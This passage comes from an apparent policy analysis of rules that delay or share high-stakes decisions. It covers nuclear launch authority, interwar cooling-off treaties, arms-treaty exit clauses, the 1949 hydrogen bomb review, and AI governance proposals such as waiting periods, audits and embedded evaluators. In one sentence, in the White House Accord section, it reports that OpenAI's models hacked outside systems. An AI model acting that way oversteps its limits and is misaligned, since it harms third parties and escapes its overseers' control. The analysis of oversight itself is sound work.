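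The best historical evidence for this view comes from the Soviet Union. In 1977 the CIA learned that a Soviet launch needed several people's approval. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, told President Jimmy Carter that it was "probably a three-man collegial decision" and that the Soviet Union might find it very hard to launch while under attack unless the three men were always in touch. According to Green, the Soviet Union bought extra weapons and warning systems to compensate, while its General Staff pressed for a greater ability to launch on warning. The discovery contributed to a more aggressive US nuclear posture.

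A rule that requires more people to agree can therefore increase the pressure to act quickly. In the formula for a first strike, doubts about Soviet retaliation lower $F$, the harm to the United States from striking first. The rule's contribution to those doubts is hard to judge, because Soviet command systems also had technical weaknesses and American intelligence about Soviet forces was changing in other ways.

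The rule's design also matters. If each official had a 90% chance of being able to respond after an attack, a rule requiring two particular people would work 81% of the time, while one accepting any two of three would work 97% of the time. The second figure would be too high if all three were in the same city.

Green also thinks a determined president would ignore any legal limit. Dwight Eisenhower said publicly that a president who failed to act quickly in an emergency "should be hanged", and he evaded a law against sharing custody of nuclear weapons with allies. The risk that a president would ignore the law is a reason to build a second person's consent into the procedure that releases the codes, as France reportedly does, instead of relying on a statute alone.

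The argument from speed is strongest for retaliation by forces that might not survive an attack, and much weaker for a first strike in a slowly developing conflict. Moniz and Nunn expect that a war between the United States and China would probably begin with conventional weapons and develop over days or months, which would leave time for a second vote. Green's North Korean example falls between these cases. Minutes might matter there, but the president would be acting on an uncertain report of a coming attack, and a second opinion is most useful when the evidence is uncertain.

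### Keeping a person in charge of machines

AI raises the more basic question of whether a machine may act without any human consent. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. GZERO Media reports that China had previously resisted a public declaration. In an October 2024 national security memo, the United States had ruled out using AI to get around its nuclear launch procedures.

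Two years later, Trump and Xi seem to have agreed to something broader when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the result on television the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions, one that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, and another that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." The first would cover a decision to shoot down a single drone, but the second might not.

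China's version is vaguer. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) relays a state account in which Xi said that AI should always remain under human control, but the account does not mention a military rule. The United States had not published its own account by 20 November, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that Trump told reporters that day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but did not say what they would contain or when they would apply. The two presidents also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen and agreed to hold talks on nuclear risks, but their joint statement set out no steps for managing those risks, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear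 Risk Reduction* (2026).

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained what makes a military action "major", how much human involvement is enough or how anyone would monitor compliance. Checking would be difficult even with clear definitions, because a rival cannot see the instructions given to an officer who supervises an AI system, just as it could not see those given to the radar officers in Schelling's example.

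A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons is easier to believe than the same promise about conventional weapons. Leaders have their own reasons to keep control of nuclear weapons, whereas in conventional combat machines can react faster than people, so a state that keeps its promise may lose battles to one that doesn't. But the nuclear promise requires only that at least one human take part in the decision. A president with sole authority already satisfies it, so it doesn't prevent that president from deciding badly.

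Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news article, discusses whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. A commander who approves an operation may not know what the machine will later attack. Confirming each strike gives more control only if the person has time and some independent evidence. An officer who has to approve 100 targets an hour gets 36 seconds for each. An officer who sees only the system's summary will tend to repeat its mistakes.

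## Rules that make a decision wait

An officer with 36 seconds to judge a target needs more time at least as much as a second opinion. Some institutions provide more time through a cooling-off period, a fixed wait between a dispute or decision and action on it.

Waiting can help even if the decision-makers do nothing in the meantime. More evidence can arrive, such as a second sensor's reading or a test result. Frightened or angry leaders may calm down. People who oppose the decision get time to organise, which is partly why governments that have made up their minds dislike waiting. But a rival gets the same time, and may use it to arm or catch up.

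### What a 90-day wait has to achieve

Suppose a state could deploy a new technology now with a 4% chance of disaster, or test it for 90 days and cut the chance to 3%. Its rival won't wait, so the delay raises the state's chance of losing the race by two percentage points. In the test for a hasty decision, this means $p = 0.04$, $d = 0.25$ and $r = 0.02$. Leaving out the ordinary price of delay, waiting pays when

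$$0.04 \times 0.25 \times L > 0.02 \times W, \quad \text{or} \quad L > 2W$$

Disaster must therefore be more than twice as bad as losing, which corresponds to enmity below 0.5 in the race models. A government that thinks losing is nearly as bad as disaster would deploy at once, and that would be the right choice by its own values. If the rival also waits, $r$ falls to about zero and almost any useful test is worth the time.

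The best length depends on how quickly the tests stop finding things. Suppose the chance of disaster falls quickly at first and then more slowly, while the chance of losing rises steadily:

| Length of wait | Chance of disaster | Added chance of losing | The last 30 days pay if disaster is worse than losing by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 3.5% | 0.67 points | 1.3 |
| 60 days | 3.2% | 1.33 points | 2.2 |
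| 90 days | 3.0% | 2 points | 3.3 |

A state that thinks disaster is twice as bad as losing the race does best to wait 30 days. Waiting the full 90 days would leave it no better or worse off than not waiting at all. If it thinks disaster is three times as bad, it does best to wait 60 days. No government has figures this precise, so any fixed period is partly a guess.

### The Bryan treaties

In October 1904, Russian warships on their way to fight Japan mistook British fishing boats in the North Sea for Japanese torpedo boats and fired on them. Much of the British public wanted war. The two governments instead sent the dispute to an international commission of inquiry, which reported four months later, and Russia paid compensation.

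William Jennings Bryan, the US secretary of state, wanted to make such inquiries automatic. In 1913 and 1914 he signed treaties with about thirty countries, including Britain and France. If diplomacy failed, a commission of five would investigate, and neither side could declare war or begin hostilities until it reported. Each government chose one of its own citizens and one foreigner, and the two governments agreed on the fifth member. The commission normally had a year to report, after which both sides were free to fight.

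Bryan signed the treaty with Chile on 24 July 1914, a day after Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to answer an ultimatum. Neither Austria-Hungary nor Germany had such a treaty with any other country in that crisis. In May 1915 a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing 128 Americans. Bryan wanted to offer Germany an inquiry even without a treaty. President Woodrow Wilson preferred a firmer demand, and Bryan resigned.

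The best-known use of a Bryan treaty came much later, when the United States and Chile used theirs to set up a commission over a 1976 car bombing in Washington that killed Orlando Letelier, a Chilean exile, and his American colleague Ronni Moffitt. In 1992 the commission decided how much Chile should pay. The case shows that the procedure could settle a claim, but not whether it could prevent a war, because the two countries were in no danger of fighting one.

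The treaties also let a state prepare for war during the inquiry. Bryan had first proposed freezing military programmes, but most of the signed treaties left out the freeze. A state that was behind could therefore ask for an inquiry to gain time to arm.

### Three months under the League of Nations

Article 12 of the League of Nations Covenant, which took effect in 1920, extended the idea to all the League's members. They had to submit any dispute likely to cause a rupture to arbitration, a court or the League's Council, and they agreed "in no case to resort to war" until three months after the award, judgment or report. The Council had six months to report, so the wait could last up to nine months in a dispute it handled. A member that broke this rule could face sanctions under other articles, but a member could sometimes go to war lawfully after the wait.

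The three-month waiting period had little to do with the League's clearest success in stopping a fight. When Greek troops entered Bulgaria after a border shooting in October 1925, Bulgaria appealed under other articles. The Council gave Greece 24 hours to order a withdrawal and 60 hours to complete it, and Greece complied. The demand was hard to ignore because Greece was a small country and the great powers agreed.

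Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 without declaring war, and denied that its operations amounted to war. The League of Nations sent a commission under Lord Lytton to investigate, which delayed the League's decision but did not stop Japan from acting. By the time the commission reported, about a year after the invasion began, Japan controlled the territory and had set up a puppet government there.

Italy openly broke the League of Nations rule that members wait three months after an arbitration award before going to war. After Italian and Ethiopian troops clashed in December 1934, both countries went to arbitration, and on 3 September 1935 the arbitrators found neither side to blame. Italy invaded a month later. The League Council found that Italy had gone to war in disregard of Article 12, and members imposed sanctions that left out oil. The procedure did little to hinder Italy, which had spent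 the intervening months shipping troops to East Africa, and the summer rains would have held up an invasion anyway.

### The Gondra Treaty

The Gondra Treaty, which states in the Americas signed in Santiago in 1923, restricted the military preparations that the Bryan treaties had mostly allowed. Once a state took steps to convene a commission of inquiry, neither side could mobilise, mass troops on the other's frontier or prepare for hostilities. The commission had a year to report, which the parties could extend by six months, and after the report they had another six months to negotiate.

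When Bolivian and Paraguayan troops clashed in the Chaco region in December 1928, Paraguay asked for a commission under the treaty. Bolivia, which had not joined the treaty, refused and seized Paraguayan forts in retaliation. A conference of American states then arranged a separate inquiry, which both countries accepted, and the fighting stopped for a time. But the two countries used much of the lull to buy weapons, and in 1932 they went to war, which killed about 100,000 people.

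Haiti invoked the treaty and a later conciliation convention in December 1937, after Dominican troops had massacred thousands of Haitians. Within two months the Dominican Republic agreed to pay \$750,000. This was a real use of the procedures, but Haiti was too weak to attack, and the payment was small for the crime.

Waiting helped most in these disputes when both governments wanted a way out, as Britain and Russia did in 1904. The treaties may have done more than the record shows, because a government that quietly drops a plan for war leaves little evidence. But a promise to wait did not stop a state that had already decided to attack and expected a weak response.

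### Notice before leaving an arms treaty

In arms control, the waiting period usually comes before a state leaves an agreement. Without one, a state can end its restraint very quickly, as the Soviet Union did in 1961 when it resumed nuclear tests within two days of announcing that it would.

A notice period removes some of the advantage of surprise, because the departing state has to reveal its intention while the limits still bind it, which gives its rivals time to prepare. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) adds that states may join a treaty more readily if it has a withdrawal clause, because they can then leave if other members do or if conditions change.

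A state withdrawing from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) must give three months' notice and state the "extraordinary events" that have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993. As the deadline approached, it negotiated with the United States, and it suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before the notice ran out. In January 2003 it ended the suspension and claimed that only one day of the notice period remained. Many members still don't accept that it left lawfully. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

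The Non-Proliferation Treaty's three-month notice period gave diplomats time to negotiate in 1993, and North Korea stayed in the treaty for nearly ten more years. But North Korea was already suspected of hiding plutonium, and it later pursued uranium enrichment in secret. Three months' notice offers little protection when a state can do most of the forbidden work before announcing its withdrawal.

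The ABM Treaty required a state to give six months' notice before withdrawing. President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, citing the danger of missile attacks by terrorists and hostile states, and the United States left the treaty on 13 June 2002. The treaty let the departing state judge whether extraordinary events justified leaving, so Russia could object but could not block the withdrawal.

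Opponents organised during the waiting period, and thirty-two members of the House of Representatives sued Bush two days before the withdrawal took effect, arguing that he needed the consent of Congress. A court dismissed the case that December. The two presidents also used the waiting period to negotiate a treaty reducing deployed strategic warheads, which they signed in May. None of this changed the American decision, and two days after the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty ended, the United States broke ground for missile interceptors in Alaska.

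Russia responded on 14 June by declaring that it was no longer bound by START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles but had never taken effect. The notice period made the break orderly and kept the limits in force for six more months, but it could not resolve the disagreement over missile defence.

A long wait can matter more when it runs past an election. The Paris Agreement on climate change barred any state from giving notice of withdrawal for the first three years, and then required a one-year wait after notice. President Trump announced an American withdrawal in June 2017, but it took effect only on 4 November 2020, the day after an election that he lost. The United States rejoined 107 days later. When Trump returned to office in 2025, the three-year bar had expired, and the second withdrawal took only a year.

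### When a treaty runs out

A treaty with a withdrawal clause keeps its limits in place until a party acts to leave, whereas an expiry date ends them unless all parties agree to continue. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads under the treaty's counting rules. It took effect in February 2011 for ten years and permitted one extension of up to five years. The two governments agreed to extend it in 2021, days before it would have lapsed.

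The treaty could not be extended a second time. Inspections had stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe the main limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the two countries reached no binding agreement before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

Christine Wormuth, who heads the Nuclear Threat Initiative, warned in a statement on its *Nuclear Use Authority* page that this left no limits, less visibility into Russian activities and fewer tools for managing a crisis. Some of that visibility had already been lost when inspections stopped. Negotiators had known the final date for five years, far more warning than a notice period gives, but they did not agree on a successor. A deadline can force a decision, but when relations are bad, one unwilling government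 can let the limits end.

Expiry dates may also encourage preparation. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships to 35,000 tons. It was to last at least until the end of 1936, and any member could end it with two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934. By then its navy had begun designing battleships of more than 60,000 tons, but it did not start building the first until 1937, after the treaty had expired.

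### How much notice an AI agreement should require

If a treaty permits withdrawal without specifying a notice period, the default under international law is twelve months. *Exit Clauses* (Huysmans and Crombez, 2016) reports that more than half of the agreements in one large sample departed from that default.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) proposes a four-month notice period for an agreement that caps the compute used to train an AI system. He imagines that the members of NATO and China have signed, and that a state outside the agreement obtains enough chips to train a system at the limit. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so if the signatories gave notice when the outside state began building, they could resume their own work before it caught up.

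Four months would be fairly short. By Finke's reckoning, it would fall at the 28th percentile among the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau (2010) analysed in *Exit, No Exit*, so most had longer periods.

Signatories have to worry about one another as well as the outsider, and four months looks too short to protect them if the leader withdraws. The leader would already have the data centres and could start a large training run on the day its obligations ended. Its rivals might need a year to build comparable ones, since the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale site takes twelve months. Chips accumulated during the agreement would make the problem worse.

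A longer notice period protects signatories from each other's sudden exits but limits how quickly they can respond to states outside the agreement. It also gives a frightened government more reason to cheat instead of giving notice. Finke accepts that he would omit the withdrawal clause if every state able to build frontier AI had joined. Omitting it would remove the lawful way to leave, but it could not force a government to stay.

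### Who decides when to relax the limits

Finke surveyed arms and environmental treaties and found that none defined the conditions under which its work would be finished. For AI this is a serious omission, because the purpose of waiting is to learn how to proceed safely, and a permanent ban would give up the technology's benefits. He compares several possible conditions, including these:

| Condition for relaxing the limits | How well it tracks the danger | How easily states can verify it |
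|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Poorly | Easily |
| Progress in safety research and preparedness | Well | With some difficulty |
| No serious AI incidents | Moderately | Easily |
| A joint international AI project | Moderately | Easily |

Each condition would also change how people behave. If the limits ended on a fixed date, developers could prepare for a burst of activity afterwards. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could stage an AI incident. If the limits ended when a system passed a safety test, companies would work hard to pass the test, whether or not the system became safer.

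Finke therefore recommends putting the restrictions in place first and working out the conditions later. During a five-year term, a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the signatories could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. His model for postponing a difficult specification is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed its members to research before they accepted any binding cuts.

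This arrangement improves on a simple expiry date by giving somebody the job of using the time. It is weakest in the fifth year. Because extending the agreement requires consent, a government that wants the limits gone could reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension. Keeping the limits until the signatories agreed to relax them would be safer, but one government could then block relaxation forever, and fewer would join. Finke suggests letting a named subset of signatories decide, which would ease the deadlock if the states left out accepted the result.

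### Amodei's waiting period for new models

On 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed a much shorter wait for when AI begins to speed up its own development. His proposed law would bar a company that trained a significantly more capable frontier model from using it to help build an even stronger one for 60 to 90 days. According to Parekh's *AI* (2026), an analyst's newsletter, the rule would cover only companies at or near the frontier. A qualified agency could extend the period, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

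Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period for itself, with an exemption for safety and security work. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, said the company might lengthen the period, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

Some algebra shows why the comparison is apt. During the wait, researchers can still use the company's previous model. If the new model would make research $s$ times as fast as the old one, a wait of $T$ days delays progress by

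$$T\left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right)$$

With $T = 60$, the delay is 10 days if the new model makes research 20% faster, 30 days if it doubles the speed and 48 days if it makes research five times as fast. The rule slows progress only a little while progress is gradual, and more when each model is a large improvement on the last, which is when people most need time to study the new model.

The total delay may still be modest. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a model of accelerating AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. In his first essay, Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two. The delay falls short because work continues during the wait with an AI model that is only slightly worse. This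 explanation doesn't depend on the speculative forecasting model, though the exact figures do.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) harshly criticizes Anthropic's 14-day wait. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a critical level of capability, so six waits would add at most 84 days. He proposes stopping instead, which Amodei considers neither feasible nor desirable.

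Two parts of the rule would need careful drafting. The first is the word "significantly", because a company might avoid the wait by training a series of models, each only slightly more capable than the one before. The second is the exemption for safety work. It is sensible, since the wait is meant to give time for that work, but research that makes a model more reliable can also make it more useful for building its successor.

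Anthropic's experience is some evidence that a company can use a delay well. The company separately postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and Amodei said the delay helped it move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number is little guide to how serious the issues were, and the company could have fixed many of them without a delay. But the number does suggest that the work had gone undone for lack of staff.

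A legal waiting period would avoid one disadvantage of a voluntary one. Amodei notes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waits alone may fall behind. If the law binds all of them, none falls behind the others by complying, and $r$ rises only relative to foreign rivals.

Amodei wants to slow China by other means. He supports tighter export controls, limits on Chinese access to foreign data centres and better protection of American models, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). These measures might preserve the American lead, but they would make it harder to persuade China to adopt its own waiting period.

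Epoch AI estimates that the United States leads China by seven months. If Chinese progress continued unchanged, a four-month delay would reduce that lead to about three months. The remaining lead might be larger, because Chinese firms that learn from American models would probably slow down somewhat too. Three months would still be enough for one full waiting period of 60 to 90 days, but would leave little extra time if the tests found a problem that took longer to fix.

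## Independent review before a weapon or AI system is built

A waiting period gives people time to test a technology, but the tests have no effect unless somebody acts on the results. Most reviewers can only advise, though a few can stop a programme, which makes them part of a concurrence rule.

Advisory review works better than a veto only when the government can tell sound objections from mistaken ones. Suppose 5% of proposed programmes would each do harm of 100 and the rest would each bring a benefit of 10. Reviewers object to 60% of the harmful programmes and 10% of the safe ones. With a veto, they prevent an average harm of 3 per proposed programme and give up an average benefit of 0.95, for a net gain of 2.05. If they only advise, and the government accepts 90% of their sound objections and 20% of their mistaken ones, the gain is 2.51. But a government in a race has a reason to dismiss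 both kinds. If it accepts only 10% of each, the gain is about 0.2.

### The hydrogen bomb committee of 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, earlier than most American officials had expected. Edward Teller and others wanted to respond by developing a hydrogen bomb, the "Super", in which an atomic bomb would ignite fusion in heavy hydrogen. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, asked its outside scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build it. J. Robert Oppenheimer chaired this group, which Congress had empowered only to give advice.

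Eight of the nine members of the General Advisory Committee met in late October 1949. They thought a hydrogen bomb had a better than even chance of working within five years, but that only a full test could settle the matter (General Advisory Committee, 1949). Nobody on the committee would endorse a high-priority programme to develop it. The bomb could be made as large as its carrier allowed, so its main use would be to destroy whole populations. The members were also not sure it would do more damage per dollar than atomic bombs.

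The advisers disagreed about how firmly to renounce the hydrogen bomb. Six members, including Oppenheimer, wrote that "a super bomb should never be produced." Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge against such weapons. They thought the pledge could work even without inspectors, because a country developing the bomb would have to test it and others would probably detect the test.

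The six members of the majority also accepted that the Soviet Union might build a hydrogen bomb whatever the United States did. But they argued that the loss from coming second ($W$ in the test for a hasty decision) was small, because the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. The whole committee also recommended more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield and a study of how to produce more bomb material, so the country would have kept developing its nuclear arsenal under the committee's advice.

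### Truman's decision

In a memorandum published in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the Atomic Energy Commission acknowledged that it could not finally decide whether to develop the hydrogen bomb. Its five members split three to two against an immediate programme. President Harry Truman referred the matter to the secretaries of state and defence and the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told them that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not.

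On 31 January 1950 the three men met Truman for about seven minutes. Lilienthal argued against rushing. According to people who were there, Truman asked whether the Soviet Union could build the bomb, heard that it could, and concluded that the United States had no choice. He was asking about $r$, the chance that delay would let the rival get there first. The committee had already conceded that point and based its argument on $W$, which Truman does not seem to have discussed at the meeting.

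When Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in 1950, nobody knew how to build one. That August, Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) still left open whether any hydrogen bomb was feasible. The design that Oppenheimer's committee had considered turned out not to work. Early in 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a better one, which uses radiation from an atomic bomb to compress a separate fusion stage, and the committee then supported developing it. A single review at the start of a programme can easily assess a design that is never built.

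In 1954 the commission held a hearing on whether Oppenheimer was a security risk, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was among the charges. In testimony printed in Time's *THE OPPENHEIMER CASE*, he said that the opposition could not have been permanent and unqualified, but admitted under questioning that the majority's statement had opposed the whole programme and not only a crash effort. The commission's final decision to revoke his security clearance relied on other grounds, but later advisers could still see the risk of giving unwelcome advice.

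### Postponing the first test

The second chance to delay came in 1952. The State Department had asked five consultants, again led by Oppenheimer, for advice on disarmament. One of them was Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the Second World War. The first test of the new design, code-named Mike, was due on 1 November, three days before a presidential election.

The consultants wanted to postpone the test. They thought that the next president, who would have to live with the consequences, should make the decision. They also saw a last chance for the United States and the Soviet Union to agree never to test a hydrogen bomb. Fermi and Rabi had pointed out that each side could check such a ban from a distance. But the offer would look much less fair once the United States had finished its own test. Fallout from the explosion might also help Soviet scientists work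 out the design.

Officials replied that they did not know where the race stood, and that a delay would give up time for an agreement Stalin would probably refuse. More than 11,000 people were already taking part in the operation in the Pacific, and bad weather could turn a short postponement into a long one. Truman reportedly would have preferred to hold the test after the election, but he would not order a delay. Mike exploded on schedule with about 700 times the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

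The consultants had no formal part in the decision, and their advice came after stopping had become difficult. The case for a few months' delay was still stronger than the case for renouncing the bomb in 1949. Mike weighed about 80 tons and no aircraft could drop it, so postponing the test would not have deprived the United States of a usable weapon. By the following March, the country had a new president and Stalin was dead. Nobody could have predicted his death, and his successors might have refused a ban too, but a delay would have let the United States propose one to them before the test.

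### What the Soviet Union was doing

Soviet physicists had been working on a hydrogen bomb since at least 1948, so American restraint in 1950 could not have kept the programme from starting. Andrei Sakharov, one of its leading designers, later wrote that Stalin would have taken such restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. This is strong evidence against the majority's hope that the United States could lead by example.

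The Soviet test record does not show that the United States had to hurry. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of about 400 kilotons, but its single-stage design could not be enlarged indefinitely. An American fission bomb had already produced about 500 kilotons in November 1952. The Soviet Union first tested a two-stage bomb in November 1955, three years after Mike, the first American two-stage test.

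If the United States had waited for the Soviet test of August 1953 before starting, it would probably have tested in May 1956, assuming the same 33 months that passed between Truman's order and the Mike test. That would have been about six months after the Soviet Union tested a comparable bomb, and the United States would have had well over a thousand atomic bombs in the meantime. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, compared the two programmes in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* and judged that the committee's advice had been basically correct. However, York had the benefit of knowing how the race turned out. When Truman made his decision, he didn't know whether the Soviet Union would make a breakthrough as early as 1951, which would have made waiting look foolish.

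### Arms control impact statements

The committee wrote its report in secret, and the government declassified it only in 1974. Congress tried to make such assessments routine with a law of November 1975, which required the executive branch, when it requested money for a new weapon, to explain how the weapon would affect arms control. The rule covered nuclear weapons programmes and other military programmes that would cost more than \$250 million in total or \$50 million in a year.

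The department that wanted the weapon had to submit the statement. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, a small agency with little influence over the Pentagon, could examine the programme and give advice. Congress received classified statements and published shorter versions. The law expressly barred anyone from going to court over a late or empty statement. Opponents of a road or dam, by contrast, could use its environmental impact statement to hold up construction.

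Congress received the first arms control impact statements in August 1976, after it had made most of its decisions on that year's military budget. The statements were brief, and leading members of the committees that received them complained that they did not meet the law's requirements. Later statements were longer and more useful.

The best test was the neutron bomb, a warhead designed to kill mainly through radiation. Congress learned about it in June 1977 from a newspaper reporter who had found it in the energy agency's budget. The administration sent Congress a statement in July, when the Senate was already debating the funding, and Congress approved the money. President Jimmy Carter postponed production in April 1978, after public protests and an argument with European allies about who would accept the weapon. President Ronald Reagan ordered production in 1981.

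There seems to be no well-documented case of a statement alone stopping a weapon or greatly changing one. The statements did give Congress and outside critics information they would otherwise have lacked. But an author who wants a programme approved has little reason to supply the best argument against it, and Congress had not assigned anyone else to do so.

### Legal review of new weapons

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions is a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war. Its Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the treaty. The United States has not, but its Defense Department has required similar reviews since 1974.

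Military lawyers or a committee of officials usually conduct the reviews. The duty begins when a state first studies a weapon, which is early enough for a review to make a difference, and in some countries the armed forces may not buy a weapon without the lawyers' approval. However, the government reviews itself and need not show the result to anyone. Only a minority of the treaty's members are known to have a regular review procedure. Lawyers who have done these reviews report that some led to design changes, but outsiders can seldom verify this.

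The legal question in a weapons review can be narrow, and in the case of blinding lasers, diplomats and campaigners changed a US programme after lawyers had cleared it. In 1988 US Army lawyers concluded that using a laser against enemy soldiers would be lawful even if it blinded them. In 1995, after a campaign by the Red Cross and others, states agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, and the Pentagon cancelled a portable laser that critics had singled out.

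An Article 36 review also leaves out most of what worried Oppenheimer's committee. The lawyers ask whether soldiers could lawfully use a weapon, not whether building it would speed up a race or cause an accident. They would examine a military drone that uses AI, but a company can train the drone's model long before any army considers buying the drone, and Article 36 doesn't require anyone to review that training.

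### The White House Accord and evaluators inside laboratories

The main American arrangement for reviewing AI companies is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

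The companies promised four layers of control. They will monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, during both training and use. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator will check it again. An independent committee of each company's board will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems, as Mascellino describes.

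Trump called the accord "morally binding", but its terms amount to self-policing (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It has no penalties, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also has no government-appointed auditor or common method of testing. A company can therefore choose its own examiner, who may want to be hired again. The companies also did not promise to publish the results.

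The first two layers depend on executives listening to their staff. On the day of the signing, as Basu recounts, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

The government has a separate voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, accompanying an executive order of 2 June, but it has kept the rules private (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, 2026). In September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish them (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). A confidential review can protect trade secrets, but as with the hydrogen bomb committee, outsiders cannot tell whether the government ignored a warning.

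Embedded evaluators work inside a company for an outside organisation, with access close to an employee's, so they see more than ordinary auditors and can study a model before its release. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes such access for six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. Under OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), four organisations each work within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

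The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes these arrangements but thinks the companies have given evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised, because they also want to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators can detect secret racing sooner, and Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that earlier detection would help companies sustain a slower pace. Evaluators cannot stop a training run themselves, so they publish what they find and depend on a board, a government or the public to act on it.

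### Why audits may leave the race as fast as before

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, applies a model of three competing laboratories to the accord. Each laboratory decides how much of its compute to use to make AI more capable. The race begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at one laboratory ruins all three, but the first to reach the end has the best chance of winning a commercial prize.

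A racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if this lowers the total danger by at least

$$N\delta + \kappa (N-1)\pi$$

Here $N$ is the number of laboratories, and $\delta$ is the monthly discount rate, which is the cost of receiving the same profits a month later. The prize is a share $\pi$ of the industry's value, and $\kappa$ is how much a month's head start improves a laboratory's odds of winning it. With $N = 3$, $\delta = 0.25\%$, $\kappa = 7.5\%$ and $\pi = 0.5$, the threshold is about 8.3% a month.

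A common rule that maximises the three laboratories' joint profits has a threshold of only 0.25%. The rule slows all three together, so none loses ground to another. Its threshold also reflects the danger to all of them, whereas a laboratory acting alone considers only a third of the danger that its speed creates.

| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
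|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, with safety's share of compute raised from 5% to 25% | 75% | 16 months | 54% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 16 months follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates. The second row shows what might happen if audits pushed every laboratory to do much more safety work. The risk falls, but each month of delay then prevents less harm, so the laboratories race a little faster. Restraint by one laboratory does not achieve much either. If it alone cuts its research to 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs only to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57%.

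These figures depend on assumptions and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe are scenario values from the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose $\kappa$ so that racing laboratories would spend half their compute on research. If the assumed chance of catastrophe is 25%, the common rule lowers it to about 4%, a much smaller gain. The 69-month race also requires an almost complete halt to capability research, and it is hard to imagine any government imposing one.

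The conclusion about audits is more reliable than the numbers because it follows from the accord leaving each company free to choose its speed. But the laboratories in the model already know how dangerous their work is, so the model cannot represent the possibility that a real auditor might discover something that frightens a company into slowing down.

### A government power to block training

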